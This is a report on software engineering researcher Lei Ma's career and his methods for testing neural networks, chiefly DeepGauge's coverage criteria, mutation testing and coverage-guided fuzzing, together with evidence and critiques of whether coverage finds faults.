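# Lei Ma: career and research on testing AI systems

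## Who is Lei Ma, and where has he worked?

Lei Ma (馬雷) is a software engineering researcher who works on testing, analyzing and repairing AI systems. He is an associate professor at the University of Tokyo and the University of Alberta, and a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of Canada's three national AI institutes. He is best known for DeepGauge (2018), a set of measures of how thoroughly a collection of inputs exercises a neural network. He takes methods that engineers had long used on ordinary programs and adapts them to programs learned from data. His papers also cover deepfakes, video games, self-driving software and quantum programs, and, since 2023, language models and robots.

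### Neural networks and software testing

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on numerical weights learned from data, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. It consists of connected units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by its weights, adds the results and another learned number b, and applies a simple function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Layers of neurons feed one another, and the last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" or "brake". Training adjusts the weights until the answers on a large set of examples are mostly right.

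A test suite is the set of inputs used to test a program. Testing is one part of quality assurance, the activities that check and improve software throughout its life. Testers have long faced the problem that a suite may find no fault either because the program is sound or because the suite is weak. Coverage criteria, which are rules for measuring how much of a program's internal behavior a suite has exercised, help distinguish the two cases. For an ordinary program, the tester can count which lines ran. That count is nearly useless for a neural network, because much the same arithmetic runs for every input and only the numbers differ. DeepGauge and related methods therefore measure coverage using the neurons' outputs.

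Much of this work's urgency came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In a common version, the attacker starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and looks for a tiny change to its pixels that makes the model give a different answer. The two images look the same to a person. A network can do very well on ordinary test data and still fail on inputs like these, so high accuracy on that data isn't enough to show that the network is reliable.

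### Education and early work

Ma came to AI testing from conventional software. His University of Tokyo profile lists a B.E. from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2009, then an M.E. (2011) and a Ph.D. (2014) from the University of Tokyo, with half a year at the Technical University of Munich during the doctorate. *Lei Ma*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that later funded him, lists his first degree as computer science and engineering and both Tokyo degrees as electrical engineering and information systems.

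Lei Ma is a common name, so his papers are easy to confuse with other people's. The computer science bibliography dblp has separate numbered entries for thirteen people called Lei Ma. The subject of this report is *Lei Ma 0003*; number 0006 is also at the University of Tokyo, in its Graduate School of Engineering. The entry for 0003 includes a 2019 paper on what kind of body a smart-house assistant should have and a 2020 paper on judging video quality. Both may well be someone else's, because they share no coauthor with the rest of his work.

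The earliest papers that clearly fit him are about Java. In 2013 and 2014 he worked with Cyrille Artho and Hiroyuki Sato on "centralization", a way to analyze distributed applications, whose parts run as separate processes and communicate over a network. Many analysis tools can only handle one process at a time, so centralization merges the parts into a single process that these tools can analyze.

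He next presented GRT (guided random testing) in 2015 with Artho, Sato and others. A random test generator strings together calls to a program's functions with largely arbitrary arguments. This takes little effort, but many of the calls never reach the interesting code. GRT first analyzes the program and uses the results to steer the random choices. The tool entered that year's international Search-Based Software Testing competition, and according to CIFAR's profile, it won a championship and a best testing tool award.

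In another 2015 paper, Ma, Cheng Zhang, Bing Yu and Sato studied how Java's visibility rules (which parts of a program other parts may call) affect the coverage that tests achieve. A longer study of visibility and testability followed in 2017. Ma also helped to test Apache ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, by generating tests from a model of how it should behave. Much of this work was about getting automatically generated tests to reach the parts of a program that matter, and he later studied much the same question in neural networks.

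### From Harbin to Kyushu, Alberta and Tokyo

According to Amii's *Lei Ma*, after his doctorate Ma held a research fellowship on joint projects of Chiba University, the University of Tokyo, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and the National Institute of Informatics. He was also an associate professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China. Amii gives no dates for either post.

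Ma's publications turned abruptly to neural networks in 2018. A year earlier he had been writing about Java and cloud computing, and none of his 2017 papers on dblp concerns neural networks. DeepGauge appeared as a preprint in March 2018, before he moved to Kyushu University. DeepMutation followed in May, applying mutation testing to neural networks. Mutation testing judges a test suite by how many deliberately inserted faults it detects. By September there was a preprint of what became DeepHunter, a tool for fuzzing, which means automatically generating many altered inputs in search of failures. The same year he also coauthored a paper on an attack that makes a network err by causing faults in its computation.

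Ma joined Kyushu University in Japan as an assistant professor in January 2019 and became an associate professor in April 2020. There he co-led the Intelligent Software Engineering Lab. According to the university, the lab combines software engineering and AI, aiming to make software and AI systems reliable and secure.

KAKEN's *馬 雷*, his entry in Japan's database of public research grants, lists him as the leader of a 2019–2020 project on differential testing for deep learning systems in large-scale deployment. Differential testing runs the same input through two versions of a program and checks whether the results differ. It suits neural networks because developers often shrink a trained model to fit on a phone, and the smaller copy can make mistakes that the original did not. A second project, from 2020 to 2022, was on analyzing and repairing "stateful" networks, which carry a memory from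 one step of a sequence to the next.

In April 2021 he moved to the University of Alberta in Edmonton as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and Amii fellow. The chairs are the centerpiece of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which began in 2017, and provide long-term funding for a professor's research and students. KAKEN lists him as an associate professor at Kyushu through the 2022 fiscal year, so he seems to have been affiliated with both universities for about two years.

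Ma became an associate professor in the University of Tokyo's computer science department in April 2023 and kept his University of Alberta post as a part-time shared appointment. An archived listing on the University of Alberta's page *Lei Ma* shows him teaching a Thursday-evening course on advanced topics in software engineering and intelligent systems from January to April 2024. At Tokyo, he leads a KAKEN project on quality assurance for large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt), which runs from 2024 to 2026.

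Ma still appears to hold both posts. The University of Alberta's staff directory listed him as an associate professor in May 2026. The University of Tokyo's guide to its computer science laboratories, *コンピュータ科学専攻各教員研究室紹介*, lists him as having his own laboratory. His Researchr profile for the October 2026 meeting of ISSTA, a software testing conference, names both universities. He served on that meeting's research papers committee.

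It is unclear whether Ma holds the CIFAR chair in late 2026. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists 42 people whose chairs were new or renewed that May, and Ma is not among them. He is also missing from the list of chairs that CIFAR had online in July 2026, but his absence there proves very little, because that list also omits Ife Adebara and Hugo Larochelle, who are both in the May announcement. Chairs are renewed at other times of year too, and Amii (2025) announced two renewals in December 2025. CIFAR's profile of Ma, which has a 2025 copyright date, still lists him as a chair.

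### Collaborators

Ma does his research in teams, and his role in them has changed over time. He was the first author of DeepGauge and DeepMutation in 2018 and of DeepCT, a related testing method, in 2019. dblp lists no paper with him as first author from 2020 to late 2025. This is usual for someone who runs a group, and it means that other people began much of the work published under his name.

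Of Ma's main collaborators on neural networks, Jianjun Zhao of Kyushu University has worked with him the longest. By 2016 they were publishing together on reusing a library's existing tests and on tracing which statements in a JavaScript program affect a given result. Zhao led a KAKEN project on automated testing of deep learning systems from 2019 to 2021, with Ma taking part, and another in 2024 and 2025 on cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical machinery. Ma and Jianjun Zhao also published a study of typical bugs in quantum programs with Pengzhan Zhao in 2021.

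Two of the others worked at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Yang Liu coauthored DeepGauge, and many of his other papers with Ma are about security, including several on finding flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. Xiaofei Xie joined a little later and led much of the testing work. Xie is first author of DeepHunter, DiffChaser (a 2019 method for finding inputs for which two versions of a network give different results) and RNNRepair (a 2021 method for repairing networks that process sequences).

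Felix Juefei-Xu, then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was the second author of DeepGauge, and many of his later papers with Ma are about images and faces. Several of these, often with Qing Guo as first author, make adversarial examples look like something a camera might really record. One from 2020 uses motion blur, and another from that year, led by Liming Zhai, uses rain. This is a sensible direction, because rain is more likely to affect a car camera's images than someone altering their pixels one by one.

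Ma has also worked on reducing the cost of testing. Someone has to supply the right answer for each test input, which is slow and expensive when the inputs are photographs or pieces of code. Qiang Hu, a coauthor since 2018, has written a series of papers with Ma, Maxime Cordy, Mike Papadakis, Yves Le Traon and others on choosing which inputs are worth labeling. Their 2023 method, Aries, is meant to estimate a network's accuracy on new data without any labels.

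Ma's work since the move to Alberta has centered on Momentum Lab, Ma's own research group. An older Alberta biography, Future Energy Systems' *Ma, Lei*, gives its full name as the Momentum Intelligent System Engineering Lab. Its members come from software engineering, machine learning and control, according to Momentum Lab's *Team*, which doesn't name them. The papers in Momentum Lab's *Research* give some indication of who they are. Zhijie Wang coauthored six of the papers and Yuheng Huang three, and Da Song and Jiayang Song are also coauthors. All four also contributed to Ma's later work on language models or robots.

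In two 2023 papers, both with Tianyi Zhang, the group turned to helping the people who do the testing. DeepLens is an interactive tool for finding out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike a model's training data) in systems that process text. DeepSeer helps developers explain and debug networks that process sequences, by grouping a network's many internal states into few enough for a person to follow.

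The group also works on self-driving software. Autoware, an open-source project for self-driving vehicles, has a page on Ma's research at Tokyo. In a 2025 preprint, Wenhan Wang, Ma and others used language models to write small tests for Autoware's code.

### Deepfake detection

Ma's work that received press coverage was on deepfakes, which are faces, voices or videos faked by a neural network. Amii mentions articles in Synced and VentureBeat about two ideas for detecting them, one based on neuron activity and one on heartbeats. These descriptions match FakeSpotter and DeepRhythm, both from 2020. FakeSpotter, by Run Wang, Juefei-Xu, Ma and others, borrows directly from the testing work. It feeds a face to a recognition network, records which neurons respond in each layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell real faces from synthetic ones by that pattern. DeepRhythm, by Hua Qi, Guo and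 others including Ma, uses the very slight changes in skin color that occur with each heartbeat, which a camera can pick up. It assumes that faking a face disturbs this rhythm. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because they date from an earlier generation of face generators. Even at the time, researchers were working on ways to evade detectors, including some of the same people. In June 2020, the month of DeepRhythm's preprint, a team including Ma, Guo and Juefei-Xu released FakePolisher, a method for making deepfakes harder to detect, and in 2023 Ma coauthored another paper on evading detectors. A detector's success on existing fakes is therefore weak evidence that it will work on later ones, particularly once forgers know what it looks for.

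### Honors

Ma's main honors are four Distinguished Paper Awards from ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, and a best paper award from the journal *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* (TSE). The conferences are Automated Software Engineering (ASE) and Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE). The years are a bit of a mess. CIFAR's profile disagrees with ICEA's *Keynote Speech Information*, a speaker biography from a conference that the University of Tokyo hosted, and neither says which papers won. Setting both against dblp narrows things down:

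| Award | Year in CIFAR's list | Year in ICEA's list | Candidates on dblp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGSOFT, at ASE | 2015 | 2016 | Two GRT papers in 2015; nothing in 2016 |
| SIGSOFT, at ASE | 2018 | 2018 | DeepGauge |
| SIGSOFT, at ASE | 2019 | 2018 | Two full-length papers in 2019; no second paper in 2018 |
| SIGSOFT, at FSE | 2023 | 2023 | Three papers |
| TSE best paper | 2023 | 2022 | A survey of machine learning testing in the 2022 volume; three papers in 2023 |

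CIFAR's years for the ASE awards look right. ICEA's years would require Ma to have one ASE paper in 2016 and two in 2018, but dblp lists none in 2016 and one in 2018. If CIFAR's years are right, DeepGauge is the only possible winner for 2018. For 2015, the main GRT paper is a more likely winner than its companion paper on the tool, which is half as long.

The 2019 award could be for Wuji, a system that learns to play combat games to find their bugs, or for a study of how deep learning software behaves across frameworks and devices. The three FSE papers from 2023 cover faulty dependencies in deep learning software, the robustness of systems that combine several sensors, and DeepRover, an attack on image classifiers. The two lists give no reason to favor any one of these papers.

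The two years given for the journal award may be the year of the volume and the year of the ceremony. If the award was for 2022, as ICEA lists it, the winner must be the survey of machine learning testing that Ma wrote with Jie Zhang, Mark Harman and Yang Liu, because it is his only paper in that year's volume. CIFAR also lists a 2018 Baidu-NASAC Academic Star Award, given by the software engineering committee of the China Computer Federation.

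## What does he say about making AI safe?

Ma thinks AI needs the engineering discipline that other software already has, with clear requirements, controlled data, testing at every stage and tools for finding and repairing faults. In his texts, safety mostly means that a system works reliably and resists attack. He wrote the longer texts with coauthors, and only short abstracts of talks appear under his name alone. The details below are therefore shared views, and it's hard to tell which began with him.

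### Secure deep learning engineering

Ma's fullest statement on making AI safe is *Secure Deep Learning Engineering*, which dates from October 2018, the year he turned to neural networks. In it, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) argued that companies were rushing out products based on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) without systematic engineering guidance, quality standards or mature tools. They wrote that most AI researchers concentrated on theory and algorithms, and that the problem was too broad for any one research community. They proposed a new discipline combining deep learning, software engineering and security.

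They based this partly on a study of the literature. A program collected papers published since 2000 at AI, software engineering and security conferences, filtered them by keyword and followed up the related work they cited. Three of the authors then sorted the results by hand. They reported 223 papers: 86 on security and privacy, 65 on interpretability, 53 on testing and verification, and 17 on datasets. These add up to 221, and the authors don't account for the other two. The counts are weak evidence in any case, because the keywords included "security", "testing" and "robustness", so the totals partly reflect what the authors searched for.

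The main part of the paper divides development into seven phases and describes problems in each. A network that reads road signs for a car can illustrate these problems (the example is not from the paper).

The first phase is setting requirements. A requirement for an ordinary program is usually a rule, but for a system that reads road signs it would be a statistic, such as reading 99% of them correctly. A target like that gives a missed stop sign the same weight as a misread parking sign. The authors left open whether requirements should be statistics, rules or a mixture.

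Next, the developers collect photographs and label them. The authors say most research took the quality of such data for granted. The photographs might all come from sunny days, or tired labelers might mix up two speed limits. An attacker could also slip in images with false labels, which is known as poisoning.

In the third phase, the developers choose the network's structure and write the program that will train it. They usually build on a framework, a software library such as TensorFlow that supplies the common parts. Even when the design is correct in theory, a bug in the framework or in a hardware driver can make the computer carry it out incorrectly.

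The next step is training, which may take several rounds. Developers typically see little more than the accuracy and the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. If the sign reader stops improving, the cause could be its structure, the training program or the hardware settings, and these two numbers do little to show which. The authors wanted proper debugging and monitoring tools for this phase.

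The fifth phase is testing and verification. Verification means proving that a property holds for every input in some range. AI researchers mainly checked accuracy on a prepared set of images. Ma and his coauthors wanted developers to look for defects and measure robustness and efficiency too. But nobody can test every photograph of a road sign, and it was unclear which criteria would justify confidence in a test suite. DeepGauge was an early attempt at such criteria.

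Deployment can introduce new faults. Shrinking the sign reader to fit a car's computer, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, can cause mistakes, as it can on a phone. Moving the network to a different framework can also cause mistakes.

The last phase is maintenance. If a country introduces a new sign, the developers have to retrain the network, and it may get worse at recognizing the old signs. They can rerun the earlier tests to catch this, but the authors left open how best to update a network.

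Security can fail in almost any of these phases. Ma and his co-authors complained that researchers were publishing attacks almost monthly, followed by defenses that other researchers soon broke. They believed that many of these weaknesses were closely related to poor quality control. This is convincing for poisoning, since checks on the data would catch some of it, but less so for adversarial examples, which also fool networks built from clean data and correct code. Ma and his co-authors acknowledged that nobody fully understood why networks were vulnerable to such examples.

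### What counts as a bug

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey with Ma as the third of four authors, defines a machine learning bug as any imperfection that makes a system's actual condition differ from the required one. The imperfection may lie in the data, the training program or the framework. A system that reads signs can therefore have a bug even if all its code is right, for example because its training data include too few photographs taken at night. The definition also depends on a good requirement. If the requirement is only 99% accuracy, one misread sign doesn't prove there is a bug.

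Because labeling test inputs is expensive, testers sometimes rely on metamorphic relations, which are known relationships between the answers to related inputs. For example, making a photograph of a sign slightly brighter shouldn't change how the network classifies it. A tester can check this without knowing what the sign is.

The survey covers eight properties worth testing. The most basic is correctness:

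E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

Here h(x) is the network's answer to an input x, c(x) is the right answer, and D is the distribution of inputs that the network will receive in future. Testers don't have those inputs, so they estimate correctness as the share of right answers on a test set.

Robustness is how well a system stays correct when something disturbs it. The authors measure it as r = E(S) − E(δ(S)), where E is correctness, S is the system, and δ(S) is the system after the disturbance. A smaller r means the system is more robust. If a sign reader gets 99% of signs right in clear weather and 90% in rain, r is 0.09.

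They define resistance to adversarial examples more strictly. A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image within a set distance of x. Testing can find an image that gets a different answer, but it can't show that none exists, because it tries only some of the images within that distance. Verification could determine whether one exists, but it works poorly on large networks.

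The other properties are security, privacy, efficiency, fairness, interpretability (how well a person can understand the cause of a decision) and "model relevance" (whether a model is more complex than its data justify). Of the 144 papers in the survey, 93 focused on correctness and robustness. Around 120 dealt with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and just one tested reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward. So in 2019 most of the field's methods were for testing systems like the sign reader, and much less was known about testing systems that choose their own actions.

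Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing after release, because test data rarely represent future conditions fully. One way is to monitor the running system for violations of its requirements. Another, better suited to websites than to cars, is to give two groups of users different versions and compare the results.

### What has changed since 2018

Ma's basic message has stayed much the same. Momentum Lab says in an undated statement on its website that foundational research by the AI community isn't enough, and that software engineering, control and other fields must contribute to a new one called "Machine Learning System Engineering". The newest paper listed with it is from April 2023. According to its home page, the lab's main aim is quality assurance that works for intelligent software in general, rather than for one application.

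In the abstract of his 2024 keynote, which ICEA published, Ma applied the 2018 complaint to large language models and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. He wrote that these systems were developing quickly, often without comprehensive quality assurance, and still lacked integrated standards and mature tools. He seems to have thought that six years of research, including his own, had not solved the problem.

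He changed his position more on requirements. In October 2024, Ma, Paolo Arcaini and Zhi Jin organized a research meeting at Shonan, Japan. In their description of it, the National Institute of Informatics' *Trustworthy Machine Learning System Engineering Techniques for Practical Applications*, they assume that some misbehavior is inevitable and total correctness impossible. They therefore propose ranking requirements by the hazard of failing to meet them, and using this ranking to guide training, testing and debugging. The makers of a sign reader, for example, would put far more effort into stop signs than into parking signs. This is a clear improvement on a single accuracy target, and it partly answers the question that the 2018 paper left open. The organizers' long-term goal was "Engineerable AI", learned software that developers could engineer at every stage as they now do ordinary software.

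By 2025 Ma was speaking about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. Many agents rely on foundation models, large models that serve as the basis for many applications. In the abstract of a September talk, included in East China Normal University's notice *9月24日:Jing Sun & Lei Ma* (2025), he wrote that the growing complexity and "centralization" of these models made trustworthiness harder to ensure. He didn't elaborate, but he probably meant that many products now depend on a few models, so a fault in one can spread widely. A November notice from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, *Trustworthiness Assurance of Intelligent Systems in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), announced a talk by him with the same title.

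Ma came closest to discussing wider social harms in the description of another Shonan meeting, which he organized with Fuyuki Ishikawa, Foutse Khomh and Shaukat Ali for November 2025. The National Institute of Informatics' *Engineering Trustworthy Foundation Models* lists discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy, violations of intellectual property and environmental damage, along with hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). The organizers treat all of these as problems for engineers to address, and also ask which tasks suit foundation models. Searches found no statement by Ma on catastrophic risk, AI alignment, regulation or a pause in development.

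He has complained about the lack of standards since 2018, and he has also been involved in standards work. An undated profile by Future Energy Systems describes him as a member of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee through which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC develop standards for AI, and says he works on AI system engineering there. The profile lists three SIGSOFT awards rather than four, so it is probably from before the 2023 award. It's unclear whether he is still a member or which standards he worked on.

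### Is testing enough?

The amount of testing required is a serious problem for systems that could kill people. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025) that testing alone can't provide enough confidence in such systems, whether or not they contain AI.

Their main example is the airliner. All the aircraft of one type may make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights over their working lives, at about 90 minutes each, and regulators expect no catastrophic failure in all that time, which means a failure rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If engineers test a system for n hours, see no failures and know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half. (If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of surviving m more hours is n/(n + m), which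 is one half when m = n.) To support a rate of 10⁻⁹, they would have to test for about 10⁹ hours, which is 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

Aircraft nevertheless get certified, because engineers understand how they work. They examine the design and construction until they have good reason to think that there are few or no faults. With that confidence, n hours without failure can justify expecting about 10n more. They also don't need to cover the aircraft's whole working life at once. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first year of service might require confidence for 10⁵ hours, which 10⁴ hours of testing without failure would provide. Developers of neural networks can't reason this way, because nobody understands how the networks work well enough to justify the initial confidence.

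Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust the network as little as possible and to surround it with simpler systems that catch its mistakes. Most of Ma's work fits what they call the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers instead try to make the AI itself reliable through careful training, testing and restrictions.

His life-cycle view answers part of the objection. He has never proposed relying on testing alone, and most of the seven phases are about preventing faults or handling change. According to Amii, his research covers whole systems as well as single models, and includes diagnosing and repairing faults. The 2024 proposal to rank requirements by hazard is close to how Bloomfield and Rushby think a safety argument should begin.

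But developers can follow a careful process and still not know what the network has learned. Clean data and correct training code make faults less likely, but they don't show by how much, so they can't justify a figure like 10⁻⁹. Ma and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that the difficulty of interpreting networks could be a root cause of the problems in all the areas they surveyed. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection is based on the same difficulty, which the seven phases don't remove.

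None of the seven phases deals with safeguards outside the network, either. For instance, a car could slow down wherever its map shows a stop sign, even if the sign reader reports nothing. This would help with permanent signs but not with a temporary one at roadworks, which the car has to see. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for self-driving cars often need AI to perceive their surroundings, and conclude that both guards and reliable AI are necessary. Ma's methods would then make the sign reader fail less often, so that less depends on the guards. When the stakes are lower, Bloomfield and Rushby think that statistical testing, experience in use and some analysis can together make a plausible case for a system. That might be enough for a sign reader that reminds a human driver of the speed limit, but not for one that decides whether a driverless car stops.

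## How do his methods test a neural network, and do they find its faults?

Ma's best-known methods, DeepGauge, DeepMutation and DeepHunter, are all from 2018. His teams tried them on networks that classify images, and the methods do find wrong answers. It is much less clear whether a test suite with higher coverage finds more faults. Some of the best evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* by Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), a study that Ma coauthored.

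### DeepGauge's coverage measures

*DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and colleagues, introduced neuron coverage, the first coverage criterion for neural networks. It counts a neuron as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a fixed threshold. This measure is crude because a threshold that suits one neuron may be far outside another's usual range. *DeepGauge* (2018), by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, instead compares each neuron with its own behavior on the training data.

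The tester first runs the training data through the finished network and records the lowest and highest output of every neuron n, written lowₙ and highₙ. The tester then splits the range between them into k equal sections, runs the test suite T and notes which sections the outputs fall in. The k-multisection neuron coverage is the share of all sections that the suite reaches:

KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (number of n's sections that T reaches) / (k × |N|)

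Here |N| is the number of neurons, and the sum runs over all of them.

A test can also push a neuron outside the range seen in training, into what Ma and colleagues called the corner-case region. Suppose that U neurons go above their highₙ on at least one test, and L neurons go below their lowₙ on at least one. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts both, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the high outputs:

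NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

For example, if a single neuron's outputs on the training data ranged from 0 to 1 and k is 5, each section is 0.2 wide. Five tests give outputs of 0.05, 0.15, 0.42, 0.90 and 1.3. The first two fall in the lowest section, 0.42 in the middle one and 0.90 in the highest, so multisection coverage is 3/5. The output 1.3 is above the range and no output is below it, so boundary coverage is 1/2 and strong activation coverage is 1/1.

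Full boundary coverage is often impossible. Many networks, including all those in the DeepGauge experiment, use a function that turns negative values into zero. If a neuron's lowest output in training was zero, no test can produce a lower one.

DeepGauge also has two measures for whole layers. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. For top-k neuron patterns, the tester lists the k most active neurons in every layer for each test, then counts the different lists.

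### The DeepGauge experiment

Ma's team measured coverage on five networks. LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 are small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 are much larger and sort photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 categories. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons and ResNet-50 has about 94,000. For each network, the team first measured coverage with ordinary test images (10,000 digits or 5,000 photographs), then added an equal number of adversarial examples and measured it again.

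They made the adversarial examples with four known attacks. FGSM changes the pixels once, by a small amount, in the direction that increases the network's error, and BIM does the same in many smaller steps. JSMA changes an image to make the network give a chosen wrong answer. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a very small change that makes the network give a wrong answer. The team couldn't get JSMA to run on the two ImageNet networks, so they used only the other three attacks on those.

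Coverage usually rose. These are the results for LeNet-4 with JSMA and ResNet-50 with BIM:

| Measure | LeNet-4, ordinary | LeNet-4, with JSMA | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, with BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multisection coverage, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% | 22.8% | 29.6% |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Strong activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
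| Top-1 neuron patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 4,999 | 9,998 |

Neuron coverage, by contrast, hardly changed when the team added the same adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues concluded that their criteria could detect differences that neuron coverage missed, and that a suite with higher coverage might be more likely to reveal defects. But they acknowledged that increasing coverage doesn't necessarily reveal new defects.

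But adding the adversarial examples doubled the size of each suite, and the team didn't try adding the same number of ordinary or noisy images. One image can reach only one section of each neuron, so with 10,000 sections to fill, almost any new images will raise multisection coverage. The pattern counts for ResNet-50 are even less informative because they nearly equal the number of images. The 5,000 ordinary photographs produced 4,999 patterns, and 10,000 images produced 9,998.

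The evidence for boundary coverage is stronger because the experiment included a partial control, though the team probably didn't intend it. On VGG-19, adding FGSM images raised boundary coverage from 2.8% to 8.7%, but adding the same number of Carlini-Wagner images raised it only to 2.9%, so the size of the suite can't explain the whole FGSM increase. But the Carlini-Wagner images were also made to fool the network, so boundary coverage seems to depend more on how strongly an image disturbs the neurons than on whether the network gets it wrong.

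### Inserting faults and generating tests

In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used mutation testing to judge test suites instead. Their tool has 16 ways to make a faulty copy of a network, called a mutant. Eight of them duplicate, delete, mislabel, reorder or add noise to some of the training data, or change the training program, for example by removing a layer. The tool then has to train each of these mutants from scratch, which is slow. The other eight change the finished network directly, for example by shifting some weights at random, swapping two neurons or blocking a neuron's output.

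For ordinary programs, the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects. This works poorly for neural networks, because a large set of images will catch almost any mutant. Ma and colleagues therefore counted classes, such as the ten digits. A suite "kills" a class in a mutant if it includes an image of that class that the original network gets right and the mutant gets wrong:

mutation score = Σₘ (classes killed in mutant m) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

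DeepMutation's main experiment compared test suites drawn evenly from all ten classes with suites of the same size drawn mostly from one class. The even suites scored higher in every setting. The score counts classes, so it favors even suites almost by design, but the mutants also made more errors on them. For example, when a network for small color photographs was mutated by adding faults to its data or training code, the mutants got 17.20% of an even set of test images wrong, compared with 13.44% of a skewed set. So DeepMutation can recognize a badly unbalanced suite, which is a fairly easy case. It's less clear whether it can find subtler gaps, or whether suites that catch these artificial faults also catch real ones.

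Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, used coverage to steer fuzzing. DeepHunter works as a loop:

1. It picks a batch of images that the network classifies correctly, favoring batches it has used less often.
2. It changes their brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or shifts, scales, shears or rotates them. It limits these changes so that a person would still see the same thing.
3. It runs the new images through the network and saves any that the network gets wrong.
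4. If the remaining images raise coverage, it adds them to the pool for further changes. Otherwise it discards them.

The team ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each of seven networks with each of six criteria as its guide. Across all the networks, it found about 19,500 failures with neuron coverage, 34,600 with multisection coverage, and between 49,000 and 49,500 each with boundary, strong activation and top-k coverage. It found the most, 54,200, with a criterion based on the least active neurons.

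Multisection coverage rose by far the most during fuzzing, from an average of 28.8% to 75.8%, but four other criteria led to more failures. So a large rise in coverage is a poor guide to how many failures a fuzzer will find, at least across different criteria. Xie and colleagues also didn't run the fuzzer without coverage guidance. Random changes to images produce failures too, so the totals don't show how much the guidance helped.

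### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

By 2020, several teams had found reasons to doubt neuron coverage. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the original version, from DeepXplore, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). According to a summary by Xie, Li and colleagues in *NPC* (2022), neuron coverage had no strong or positive correlation with finding defects, with how natural the tests looked or with how evenly they drew out the network's possible answers. One reason is that a handful of inputs can be enough to cover every neuron. These results are strong evidence against DeepXplore's measure, but DeepGauge's finer criteria take more inputs to satisfy.

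Other criticism was broader. Zenan Li and colleagues compared suites of equal size that contained different shares of naturally misclassified images, and found that existing criteria couldn't distinguish between them. This test is harder than the DeepGauge experiment because suite size stays fixed. Yizhen Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation between coverage and a network's robustness. Ren and colleagues also list a 2020 study of coverage and model quality by Shenao Yan and colleagues among the works that exposed the limits of these criteria.

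A more basic objection is that hunting for single failures may be the wrong goal. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, pointed out that developers expect a network to get some inputs wrong, so they learn little from one more wrong answer. They need to know how accurate the network will be where they plan to use it. A hospital, for instance, may have plenty of scans from its own patients but only enough money to have experts label a few. Like DeepGauge, the method that Li's team proposed divides neurons' outputs into sections. It picks a small sample of scans whose spread across the sections resembles that of all the scans, rather than trying to reach every section, and the hospital labels only that sample. In experiments, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling for an equally precise estimate of accuracy.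 This seems a better use of the sections, because testers can check the estimate against the network's real accuracy.

Ma and his collaborators responded to the criticism in two ways. In *Cats Are Not Fish* (2020), David Berend, Xie, Ma and others argued that testers should pay attention to out-of-distribution inputs. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs will misclassify a fish, but that error is little evidence of how well it recognizes cats. A fuzzer that produces many such inputs will have a misleadingly high failure count. Boundary coverage may encourage this, since it rises only when a neuron's output leaves the range seen in training.

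Xie and colleagues proposed Neuron Path Coverage in 2022 to try to measure something closer to the network's reasoning. The method starts from the score the network gives its chosen answer and works backward, dividing credit for that score among the neurons in each layer. The neurons with the most credit form the "critical decision path" for that input. The method groups similar paths from the training data, then measures how widely the tests vary around them.

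The team checked that the paths mattered by setting the outputs of their neurons to zero. On one digit-reading network, the paths contained an average of 12.8% of the neurons in each layer. Zeroing these neurons changed 95.8% of the network's answers, while zeroing all the others changed only 1.9%. This shows that the method finds neurons that the answer depends on, but a test that takes a new path doesn't necessarily reveal a new fault. So the team also used Zenan Li's harder test, which replaces some correctly classified images with misclassified ones while keeping the suite the same size. They reported that path coverage could distinguish these suites, which is better evidence than DeepGauge had.

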